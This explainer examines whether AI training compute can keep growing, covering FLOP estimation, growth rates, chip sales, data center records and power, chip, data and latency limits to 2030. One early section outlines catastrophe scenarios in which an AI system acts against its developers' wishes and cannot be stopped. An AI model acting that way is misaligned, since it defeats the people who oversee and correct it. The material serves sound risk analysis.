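# Can AI compute growth continue? The growth assumptions behind catastrophic-risk scenarios

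## What compute growth is and why risk scenarios depend on it

In artificial intelligence (AI), compute means the arithmetic that computer chips perform to build and run AI systems. Developers train a modern AI model by passing large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. With more compute, they can train a larger model, use more data, or both. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010. Fifteen years at that rate amount to more than a billionfold increase. Many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe assume that this growth will continue. How soon the catastrophe happens, and sometimes whether it happens at all, depends on the growth rate the writers chose.

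### Measuring a training run

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second.

Developers often keep the figure to themselves, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods guide of a research organisation that keeps public data on AI development, describes two main ways. An estimator who knows the model's design can count the operations. Each parameter costs about two FLOP (a multiplication and an addition) when a piece of data passes forward through the model, and the backward pass that adjusts the parameters costs twice as much again. For a standard language model this gives roughly 6 × parameters × pieces of training data. An estimator who knows the hardware can use an identity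 that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues also set out:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds of training

Peak speed is the figure on the chip's specification sheet. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a real run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30–50% because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, running at 40% utilization for 90 days. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, and the product is

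100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

These inputs match a real cluster. The H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to the specifications Lockwood lists. xAI's Colossus 1 data center held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by September 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, probably took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fifteenth of the total in the worked example. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

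Such estimates are rough. Epoch treats its best-documented figures as accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, and its most speculative, including the one for GPT-4, to within a factor of 31. Compute has historically grown by only about a factor of 4 a year, so comparing two individual models can easily mislead, and a trend fitted to many models is more reliable. The estimates also depend on what counts as one operation. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Epoch does not adjust for this in its database. A developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training could therefore report up to twice the FLOP from the same chips in the same time.

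### How growth factors combine

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year. Growth of 50% is a factor of 1.5x, and 4x a year means each year's figure is four times the last. Training compute is the product of quantities such as the number of chips, their speed and the training time, so its growth factor is the product of theirs. A company that doubles its chips, moves to chips 1.5 times as fast and trains for 1.2 times as long increases its training compute 3.6x.

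Epoch AI has split the historical trend for leading models in this way, using data from 2018 on. Peak chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and the length of training 1.53x. Together these multiply to about 3.6x, below the 4.2x that the same analysis measured directly. Epoch attributes the difference to missing data, since many models lack one or more of the figures. Among models with all three figures, growth was 4.3x a year. Utilization may have added another 1.1x, but only 22 models had an estimate for it.

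Companies can buy more computing power by spending more or by getting more for each dollar. Capital expenditure (capex), the money that companies put into long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, has been rising by about 70% a year at the largest cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also calculates that price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys, has risen about 45% a year since 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.45 gives about 2.5x a year, the same rate at which Epoch AI finds that sales of new computing capacity have grown since 2024. The match is partly luck, because capex also pays for buildings and power equipment, and price-performance moves in jumps. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell,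 took over the market.

A company can also increase its computing power by taking a larger share of existing chips. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects that the world's computing power will grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's share will grow 1.5x a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 3.4x a year in that company's computing power.

A company can increase its computing power faster than the world total grows only by taking a larger share, which cannot continue indefinitely. In Epoch's example, two companies together hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five, after which they can grow little faster than the world does. Training runs also cannot keep getting longer at the same rate, since a 90-day run that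 lengthened 1.53x a year would last two years by the fifth year. A measured growth rate of 4x a year can therefore include parts that will not last, and anyone extrapolating from it needs to identify them.

Growth rates often appear as doubling times instead. With growth factor g, a quantity multiplies by g^(m/12) over m months, and setting that equal to 2 gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

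where ln is the natural logarithm. A factor of 1.5x a year means a doubling every 20 months or so, 2.5x about every 9 months, and 4x every 6 months. Nine months and six may look like neighbours, but after four years the slower rate has multiplied compute by 39 and the faster one by 256.

### Stock and yearly additions

Training compute describes one model. To measure the computing power available to a company or the world, analysts count chips and convert them to a common unit, since chips differ in power. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch calls the measure an imperfect proxy because real performance can diverge from the peak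 figures on specification sheets.

The compute stock is the computing power of all AI chips in service at one time. Yearly additions are the computing power of the chips that companies sell or install during a year. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at its start, plus additions, minus the chips that owners retire. Leaving retirements aside, the stock's growth factor is

1 + (this year's additions / stock at the start of the year)

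and nothing in this expression ties it to the growth of the additions themselves. In 2025, Epoch estimates, the world's stock tripled while additions were 2.7x those of 2024.

The difference grows when additions stop rising. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. That total had tripled during the year, which implies additions of about 13.3 million. The table extends these figures under two assumptions and ignores retirements. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

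| End of year | Stock if additions stay at 13.3 million a year | Growth of stock | Stock if additions grow 2.5x a year | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million H100e | 3x | 20 million H100e | 3x |
| 2026 | 33 million | 1.7x | 53 million | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 47 million | 1.4x | 137 million | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 60 million | 1.3x | 345 million | 2.5x |

If the amount of compute added each year stays flat, the stock still triples in three years, though its annual growth factor falls towards 1. If additions grow at a steady 2.5x a year, the stock's growth factor also settles at 2.5x. A slump in chip sales therefore affects the stock late and less sharply. Flat spending slows growth less than flat additions do, because each year's money buys more compute as price-performance improves.

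Chip retirements hardly matter while growth is fast, because most chips in service are less than two years old. Retirements would matter after a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the likely lifespan of Nvidia's chips at three to six years. If every chip lasted five years, the flat path in the table would level off at about 67 million H100e around the end of the decade.

Published figures do not always distinguish the stock of compute from additions to it. Early in 2026 Epoch AI reported that "total available computing capacity" was growing 3.3x a year, a phrase that suggests the stock, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. Chips are also sold before they are in use. If they take one quarter to install, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The chips a company owns can also differ from the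 chips it uses, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats these as separate quantities. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the chips they use.

### From compute to catastrophe

The scenarios connect these quantities to disaster in four steps. First, more compute produces more capable AI systems. Second, developers use those systems for AI research, where they speed up progress by writing code, running experiments and helping to design their successors. Third, the new systems become powerful faster than people learn to check and control them. Fourth, either a system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it (loss of control), or people use such systems for cyberattacks or biological weapons on a large scale (misuse). In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat much of this as an open possibility. They consider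 it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically, and they give AI that speeds up AI research as an example of what could cause the acceleration.

Each link is a separate claim, and compute affects each differently. Even the link from compute to capability is looser than straight-line charts suggest. The European Commission uses a threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide which models count as general-purpose AI, but it concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm note Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it compute for longer before it answers. This weakens the tie between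 capability and the size of the initial training run, but it does less to weaken the tie between capability and compute in general, because the newer techniques also use compute.

Where compute growth raises risk by automating research, the size of any one training run matters less than the share of the total compute stock that a single developer controls. That share limits how many copies of a system can do research at once and how many experiments they can run. In the AI 2027 forecast, leading companies shift compute from initial training towards research automation. For misuse, the amount of compute available to many different users may matter more. If a scenario is specified only as "compute grows 4x a year", it is unclear which of these quantities is growing.

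### Forecasts, scenarios and feasibility

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability attached. A scenario is an account of what would follow if some uncertain features of the world took chosen values. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, defines scenarios as combinations of parameters set to particular values, and recommends testing a plan against several of them. One example combines three assumptions about when human-level AI arrives (in about 5 years, in about 20, or not on any special schedule) with three about how hard such systems are to make safe, giving nine scenarios. The combination can matter more than the individual assumptions, since late arrival may look safer on its own but early arrival might be better if safety turns out to be easy. A compute growth rate can be another parameter, and the rate or level that a scenario takes as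 given is its anchor.

The argument for using scenarios starts from the poor record of prediction. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecasts narrowly beat chance, and a later tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters debated the risk of extinction for months without converging. But scenarios do not remove the need for probabilities. As Convergence Analysis grants, a plan rarely works in every scenario, so somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely. Choosing the scenarios also requires judgement. One study the group reviews had 14 parameters and more than 15 million possible combinations, so its researchers used expert forecasts to reduce them to four.

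People also confuse what is feasible with what is likely. Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 estimated that data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, a size already under discussion when the study appeared, would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That range is the largest run that electric power at a single site would allow by 2030. A run of that size may still be infeasible, because chips, money and construction crews also limit how large a run can be, and the tightest limit determines the maximum. Even a feasible run will happen only if someone is willing to pay for it.

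A central forecast, the outcome a forecaster thinks most likely, will usually fall below the lowest ceiling on growth, but a scenario meant to test plans can assume any rate up to that ceiling. Engineers design dams for floods they do not expect in any given year, and a government may likewise have good reason to prepare for compute growth of 4x a year even if it thinks 2x is more likely. Evidence that 4x is unlikely does not refute such a scenario, though proof that it is physically impossible does. Showing only that 4x is possible is not enough to justify predicting when the catastrophe will happen.

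## How fast compute has grown, by each measure

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* gave the first widely quoted growth rate for training compute. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5x a year. Growth later slowed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At 11.5x a year, the largest training run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth as much.

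OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Most of its training compute went into simulating games to produce its own training data. Epoch AI treats it and the related AlphaGo Master as outliers because they make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Since 2018, the training compute of the largest models has grown 3.3x a year with the two included and 4.2x without them.

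Researchers revised their estimates of the growth rate as data accumulated. In 2022 Epoch AI found from compute estimates for 98 notable models that compute had grown 4.4x a year since 2010, but only 2.3x a year for the largest models from 2016 on. Lohn, using Epoch's data in 2023, also found that growth for the largest models had slowed after about 2017. By May 2024 Epoch had 333 estimates and recommended 4–5x a year as the summary of recent growth and as the baseline for forecasts, before any allowance for bottlenecks. Its tentative explanation for the slowdown around 2018 was that early experiments were small compared with the chips available, so developers could scale up quickly on existing hardware until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to assemble.

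### Fitting a growth rate

To estimate such a trend, analysts plot the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and draw the best-fitting straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × years

The growth factor is 10^b, so a slope of 0.7 means about 5x a year. The result depends heavily on which models go into the fit. Epoch counts a model as notable if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognised test, matters historically or has many users. For the frontier it keeps only models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. The 2024 analysis produced these rates:

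| Models in the fit | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |

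The 9.5x rate for language models mostly reflects catching up. They started small, reached the size of the largest AI systems of any kind around 2020, and then slowed to the pace of the rest. Anyone who extrapolated from language models alone in 2020 would have assumed that this temporary rapid growth would continue. The rate since 2010 stays between 5.2x and 5.4x whether the frontier is defined as the five, ten or twenty largest models, but under the definition Epoch AI had used in 2022, the same data give 3.7x.

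The intervals come from bootstrapping. The analysts draw a new sample of models at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and fit the line again. They do this 1,000 times, and the middle 90% of the resulting rates form the interval. Short windows produce wide intervals. For the 27 months after February 2022, the estimate was 4.4x, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x.

Bootstrapping measures how much the answer depends on which models are in the list, but it cannot correct for models missing from the list. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the database had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Models enter the database some time after their training ends, and those that developers never reveal do not enter at all. The count also combines a base model with versions that developers make by training it further,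 so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model derived from it, count as one.

A better test is whether an old trend would have predicted later models. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, while 5x gives 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The record models of those months, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both within the predicted ranges. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 4–5x rate came from data that included both models. Epoch AI also checked the growth rates available to a forecaster before GPT-3, which ranged from 3.2x a year for notable models to 6.9x a year for the largest.

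By the current estimate, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, still shows 5x. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Training runs, data centers and chip sales

Training runs are only one of the things that people mean by compute growth, and other measures now show slower rates. These are the most recent figures:

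| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5x | 5 months | since 2020 |
| Computing power available to OpenAI | about 4x | 6 months | 2024 and 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest single data center | 3.3x | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| World compute stock | 2.6x | 9 months | year to mid-2026 |
| New chips sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5x | 9 months | since 2024 |

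This order makes sense because a lab can take a growing share of the world's chips, and a training run can take a growing share of the lab's chips. But a scenario writer who applies the top row's 5x to the world's chips is using twice the actual annual growth factor for new supply, and after five years the estimate will be 32 times too high.

The 4x figure for OpenAI reflects both more electricity and more efficient hardware. OpenAI reported its capacity as power, which roughly tripled in each of the two years, and Epoch AI adjusted for the chips' greater efficiency.

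Data centers are easier to observe than training runs because analysts can follow construction through satellite images and permit records. In Epoch AI's series, Colossus 1 took the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e. The record rose to 300,000 in June 2025 at the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, and to 760,000 in May 2026 at Meta's Prometheus. The series has nine records in under two years, too few for a precise growth rate, and Epoch's projections imply a pause. Colossus 2, built by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was due to reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* named it as the world's largest AI data center in November. The next clear record in the projections is a Google site with 2 million H100e in October 2027. If the record had doubled every seven months from July 2026, it would have reached almost 5 million by then.

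Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, likewise expects no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much before the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites should then open within months of each other, and Meta's Hyperion would hold 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. If Hyperion opens on time, the record will have grown about 3x a year since late 2024, though someone looking at only part of 2027 could see either a plateau or a boom.

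Even the growth of the world's chips depends on the unit. H100e measures peak arithmetic speed, which makes it a better measure for training than for inference, the running of finished models. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, must keep a long record of its work in memory, so its speed depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6x in a year, while peak arithmetic grew 2.6x.

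*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, explains the index behind the 4.6x. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request draws on 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) already in memory and adds about 1,000 more. By this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips has the capacity of eight H200s, the improved version of the H100, though its lead in peak arithmetic is far smaller. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, therefore made up about 73% of the world's capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak arithmetic. The index estimates potential throughput, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 delivered about half of what was predicted. The jump is unlikely to recur soon, since Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should raise capacity per chip by a factor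 of about 2.2. A figure close to 4.6x for that year suits scenarios in which millions of AI workers do research, but not scenarios about the size of training runs.

### Why 3.3x became 2.5x

Early in 2026, Epoch estimated that chip sales were growing 3.3x a year, but by October its estimate was 2.5x. Over five years, those rates compound to 391x and 98x. Most of the drop comes from a change in the starting date of the fit, so it doesn't show that sales slowed sharply during 2026.

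The sales figures are estimates. Nvidia reports revenue for its whole data center business, so analysts must estimate each chip's share of that revenue and divide by the chip's price. Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, brought in roughly 80% of the revenue in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's methodology notes. For the last quarter of 2023, this method gives sales of 422,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval from 356,000 to 501,000. An error in either the revenue share or the price makes the count wrong. Epoch AI's changelog records a bug that made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, so it counted too few chips.

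In the data of January 2026, from which Epoch AI derived the 3.3x (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x), quarterly sales add up as follows:

| Third quarter of | All chip makers in the data, H100e | Growth in a year | Nvidia alone, H100e | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | | 74,000 | |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3x | 343,000 | 4.6x |
| 2024 | 1,361,000 | 3.5x | 832,000 | 2.4x |
| 2025 | 3,892,000 | 2.9x | 2,373,000 | 2.9x |

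A straight line fitted to the whole period averages the surge of 2023 with the slower years after it. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly 6x, when companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A line fitted to the same January data, but only to the complete quarters from 2024 on, rises about 2.7x a year. A forecaster could therefore have reached a number close to today's without any sales data from 2026.

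The longer window gives the better forecast if surges like the one in 2023 recur, with each new use of AI setting off another rush for chips, but the shorter window is better if 2023 was the one-off start of an industry. An older series favours the one-off explanation. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3x a year from 2019, even with the first part of the boom included.

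The data also cover more companies over time. Google's chips enter at the end of 2022, and those of AMD, Huawei and Amazon at the start of 2024. Epoch AI says this has a minimal effect on the growth rate because the companies added later made less than 10% of chips at that point. Measured in H100e, however, AMD, Huawei and Amazon account for about a quarter of all sales in the data for the first quarter of 2024. Some of the 3.5x growth in the table therefore comes from better coverage. Growth in Nvidia's sales, which the data include throughout, fell to 2.4x as the H100 aged and recovered to 2.9x as Blackwell arrived, so it did not decline steadily.

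Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has been slowing further since 2024 but warns that it is not statistically significant, meaning that a constant growth rate with ordinary quarterly noise could easily have produced it. The apparent slowdown may also be another lull between chip generations, since Nvidia's accounts up to July 2026 included no sales of its new Rubin chips. Shipments also vary widely from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, more than the entire industry sold in the last quarter of 2024. The fewer than a dozen quarters of data since the start of 2024 are enough to show that growth is well below the 6x of 2023, but not enough to distinguish a steady 2.5x from a slow decline towards 2x.

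### The largest run is hard to see

Chip sales show up in company accounts, but a training run leaves few traces unless the developer describes it, and little is now published about the largest runs. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model released that August, had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February, despite its better results. It attributed this to OpenAI putting more of its effort into further training of a smaller model. Model names and test scores therefore no longer indicate how much compute a training run used.

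Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, judged that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 seems to contradict this, but the two claims may be compatible, depending on what counts as substantial and whether the total includes training after the main run. Even the best estimates for closed models can be off by a factor of 3, so outsiders cannot tell whether Grok 4 used twice as much compute as GPT-4.5, five times as much, or no more.

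There is no public estimate of training compute for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, first on its capabilities index, but Grok 4 remains the largest training run with a published figure. The 5x trend is therefore based on models up to mid-2025. Labs may have trained much larger models in secret since then, in which case the trend continues and the public record understates it. If not, compute at the frontier has been flat for over a year, and the trend line doesn't yet show it because a line fitted to six years of data changes little when growth stalls at the end.

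The record for training compute grew 4.2x a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025. If Grok 4 still held the record in November 2026, average growth since GPT-3 would be 3.1x a year. On the 5x trend, someone should have trained a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

The hardware for a training run close to that size exists. A data center with 760,000 H100e, the record as of May 2026, could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, nearly five times the compute used to train Grok 4. Colossus 2 at its planned size could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷. It is unclear whether any company has given a whole site to one model for three months, since the same chips also serve customers and run experiments. The trend could therefore have continued through 2026, but there is no public evidence that it did.

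### From 2025 to 2030

The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and compounds the annual growth factor over five years to project the largest run in mid-2030. The last column compares that run with the world's chips, assuming that the world's stock grows 2.5x a year and runs still last 90 days. Under the same assumptions as before, Grok 4's total corresponds to about 160,000 H100e working for 90 days, or 1.3% of the roughly 12.6 million that chip makers had sold by mid-2025.

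| Growth a year | Largest run in mid-2030 | Share of the world's AI chips during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1% |
| 4x | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 14% |
| 5x | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 41% |

If the largest training run grows 2.5x a year, as fast as chip sales, it keeps using the same share of the world's chips. At 5x a year, a single company would need two fifths of all AI chips for three months. Longer runs or lower-precision arithmetic could each plausibly halve that share, but labs would still have to concentrate compute far more than they do today. In May 2025, Epoch AI nevertheless used 4.6x a year up to 2030 as its median scenario, which leads to about 10³⁰ FLOP from the same starting point.

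The growth rate matters far more here than the starting point. If the estimate for Grok 4 is off by a factor of 3, every figure in the middle column shifts by a factor of 3, whereas the choice between 2.5x and 5x annual growth shifts the outcome by a factor of 32. If growth stalls, with the record staying at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP until the end of 2026 and then growing 5x a year, the record reaches 1.4 × 10²⁹ in mid-2030, less than a tenth of the figure in the table. Even steady growth of 4x a year from 2025 would carry the largest run past 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the most that Epoch AI, in its study of scaling to 2030, estimated a single site's power supply could support.

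## Testing the trend against physical limits

Epoch AI's ceiling of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a single site comes from a larger study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which examined in August 2024 whether training compute could technically keep growing about 4x a year until the end of the decade. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then a recent model, had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and six more years of growth at 4.1x a year would bring that to about 2 × 10²⁹. That is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. The study then estimated the largest training run that electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the delay when chips exchange messages) would each permit in 2030, and took the lowest of the four estimates as the limit.

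For power and chips, the calculation has the same form:

largest run = supply in 2030 × share available to one run × FLOP per second per unit of supply × length of the run

Because none of these inputs is known exactly, the researchers chose a low, a middle and a high value for each one, fitted a probability distribution to those values and sampled from it many times. Their ranges cover the middle 80% of the results. They assumed that a training run would last two to nine months.

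### Power and chips

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger than Llama's. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would do four times as much arithmetic per watt, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or around 6 gigawatts (GW).

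To see whether one developer could get that much, the researchers started from the roughly 40 GW of data center capacity in the United States in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring it to about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of this and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 GW. With the efficiency gains above, that much power for six months would allow about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

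The full range is 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The range is wide partly because AI's power is estimated as what is left of total capacity after other uses, so any error in the total becomes a proportionally larger error in AI's share. Total capacity growth of 10% a year would leave 11 GW for AI, while 20% would leave 59 GW.

A run of 8 GW would not fit on the campuses of 1 to 5 GW that Epoch AI thought likely, so a developer would have to spread it over several sites. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. Each site in the 8 GW run would process part of the data and exchange updates with the others at the end of every training step. Distance matters little, because an exchange around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre takes 110 milliseconds and 240 million of them would fit into 300 days. The volume of data is a bigger problem, because a single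 2024 network switch would need about five seconds to pass on the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters. That would cap a 300-day run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With many switches on each link, and faster ones by 2030, the cap rises to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

In 2024, chip makers were short of capacity for advanced packaging, a late stage of production that joins processors to their memory, and of high-bandwidth memory itself. Silicon wafers were plentiful by comparison. Two million H100s would have used only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI projected that output would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each chip's performance would improve 44% a year. Together, these rates imply that computing power would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Chip sales have grown 2.5x a year since 2024, which is within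 that range.

In the median projection, a single developer would have 100 million H100e for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 20 to 400 million H100e, or 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If TSMC devoted all its most advanced production to AI chips until 2030, the ceiling would rise to between 1 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

### Text, images and generated data

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after deduplication, by Epoch AI's estimate, some 30 times the largest known training set of 2024. To convert tokens into FLOP, the researchers used the Chinchilla rule, an empirical finding that compute goes furthest when a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Put into the standard formula, the rule gives

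training compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

so 500 trillion tokens support about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of 2 × 10²⁹. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, projected that models would train on roughly the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. It could happen slightly earlier if developers overtrain, meaning that they give a smaller model more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

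Images and video extend the supply. The internet holds perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI's central guess, a very rough one, is 22 tokens for each image or second, with a plausible range of 2 to 290. At 22, images and video add about 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for quality and for repeated passes over the same material, Epoch AI estimated 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens, which would support 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Because compute rises with the square of the data, a 50-fold range in tokens produces a 3,000-fold range in the compute ceiling.

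The top of that range depends on generous assumptions throughout. It assumes that a stock of six quadrillion tokens of text and images doubles by 2030, and that a model trains ten times on the best fifth of it. Epoch AI also concedes that images and video may do little for a model's reasoning. Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, could exhaust the data with a tenth of the compute or less. A developer who runs short of data can still use more compute by training a larger model on the same data, but with smaller gains.

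The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, but the study calculates how much compute generating it might take. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor, on text that the predecessor generates. Having the predecessor reason step by step takes ten times the compute per token of output, and earlier work by Epoch AI equated the resulting gain in quality with the gain from ten times the training compute. On these figures, generating a token takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute needed doubles. If compute grows 4x a year, that doubling amounts to a six-month delay. The calculation is speculative, because repeated training on generated text can degrade a model, and imperfect checking limits how much better the text can get.

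Reinforcement learning has since made generated data a normal part of training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model checks the answers, and training reinforces the attempts that succeeded. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training began with tens of millions of tokens of human-written, checkable material and produced trillions of generated tokens. *AI in 2030* concludes that human text may well run out before 2030 but data as a whole will not.

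Under this method, the scarce resource is hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematics and programming have many of them. Bengio and colleagues note that most evidence for the new reasoning techniques comes from those two fields, and experts disagree about whether the gains carry over to others. If they don't, developers could still find a use for 10²⁹ FLOP, but the extra compute would add less capability than scenarios usually assume.

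### The minimum time per training step

Latency is a different kind of limit because buying more chips does not remove it. A model learns in steps, and in each step the chips must process a batch of tokens, combine their results and update the parameters before the next step can begin. Within a step, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, forward and then backward. When many chips share a layer, they must also exchange partial results after each matrix multiplication, and each exchange takes some microseconds no matter how many chips take part.

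Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) derives a limit from this. With two matrix multiplications per layer, and one pass in each direction, there are four exchanges per layer:

minimum time per step = 4 × layers × delay per exchange

A model with 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds needs at least 4.3 milliseconds per training step, so about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens in a batch, the model can train on about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens in that time, which by the Chinchilla rule suits a model of nearly 400 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Because of this limit, called the latency wall, nobody could finish a larger run of this kind in three months on 2024 hardware, whatever they spent.

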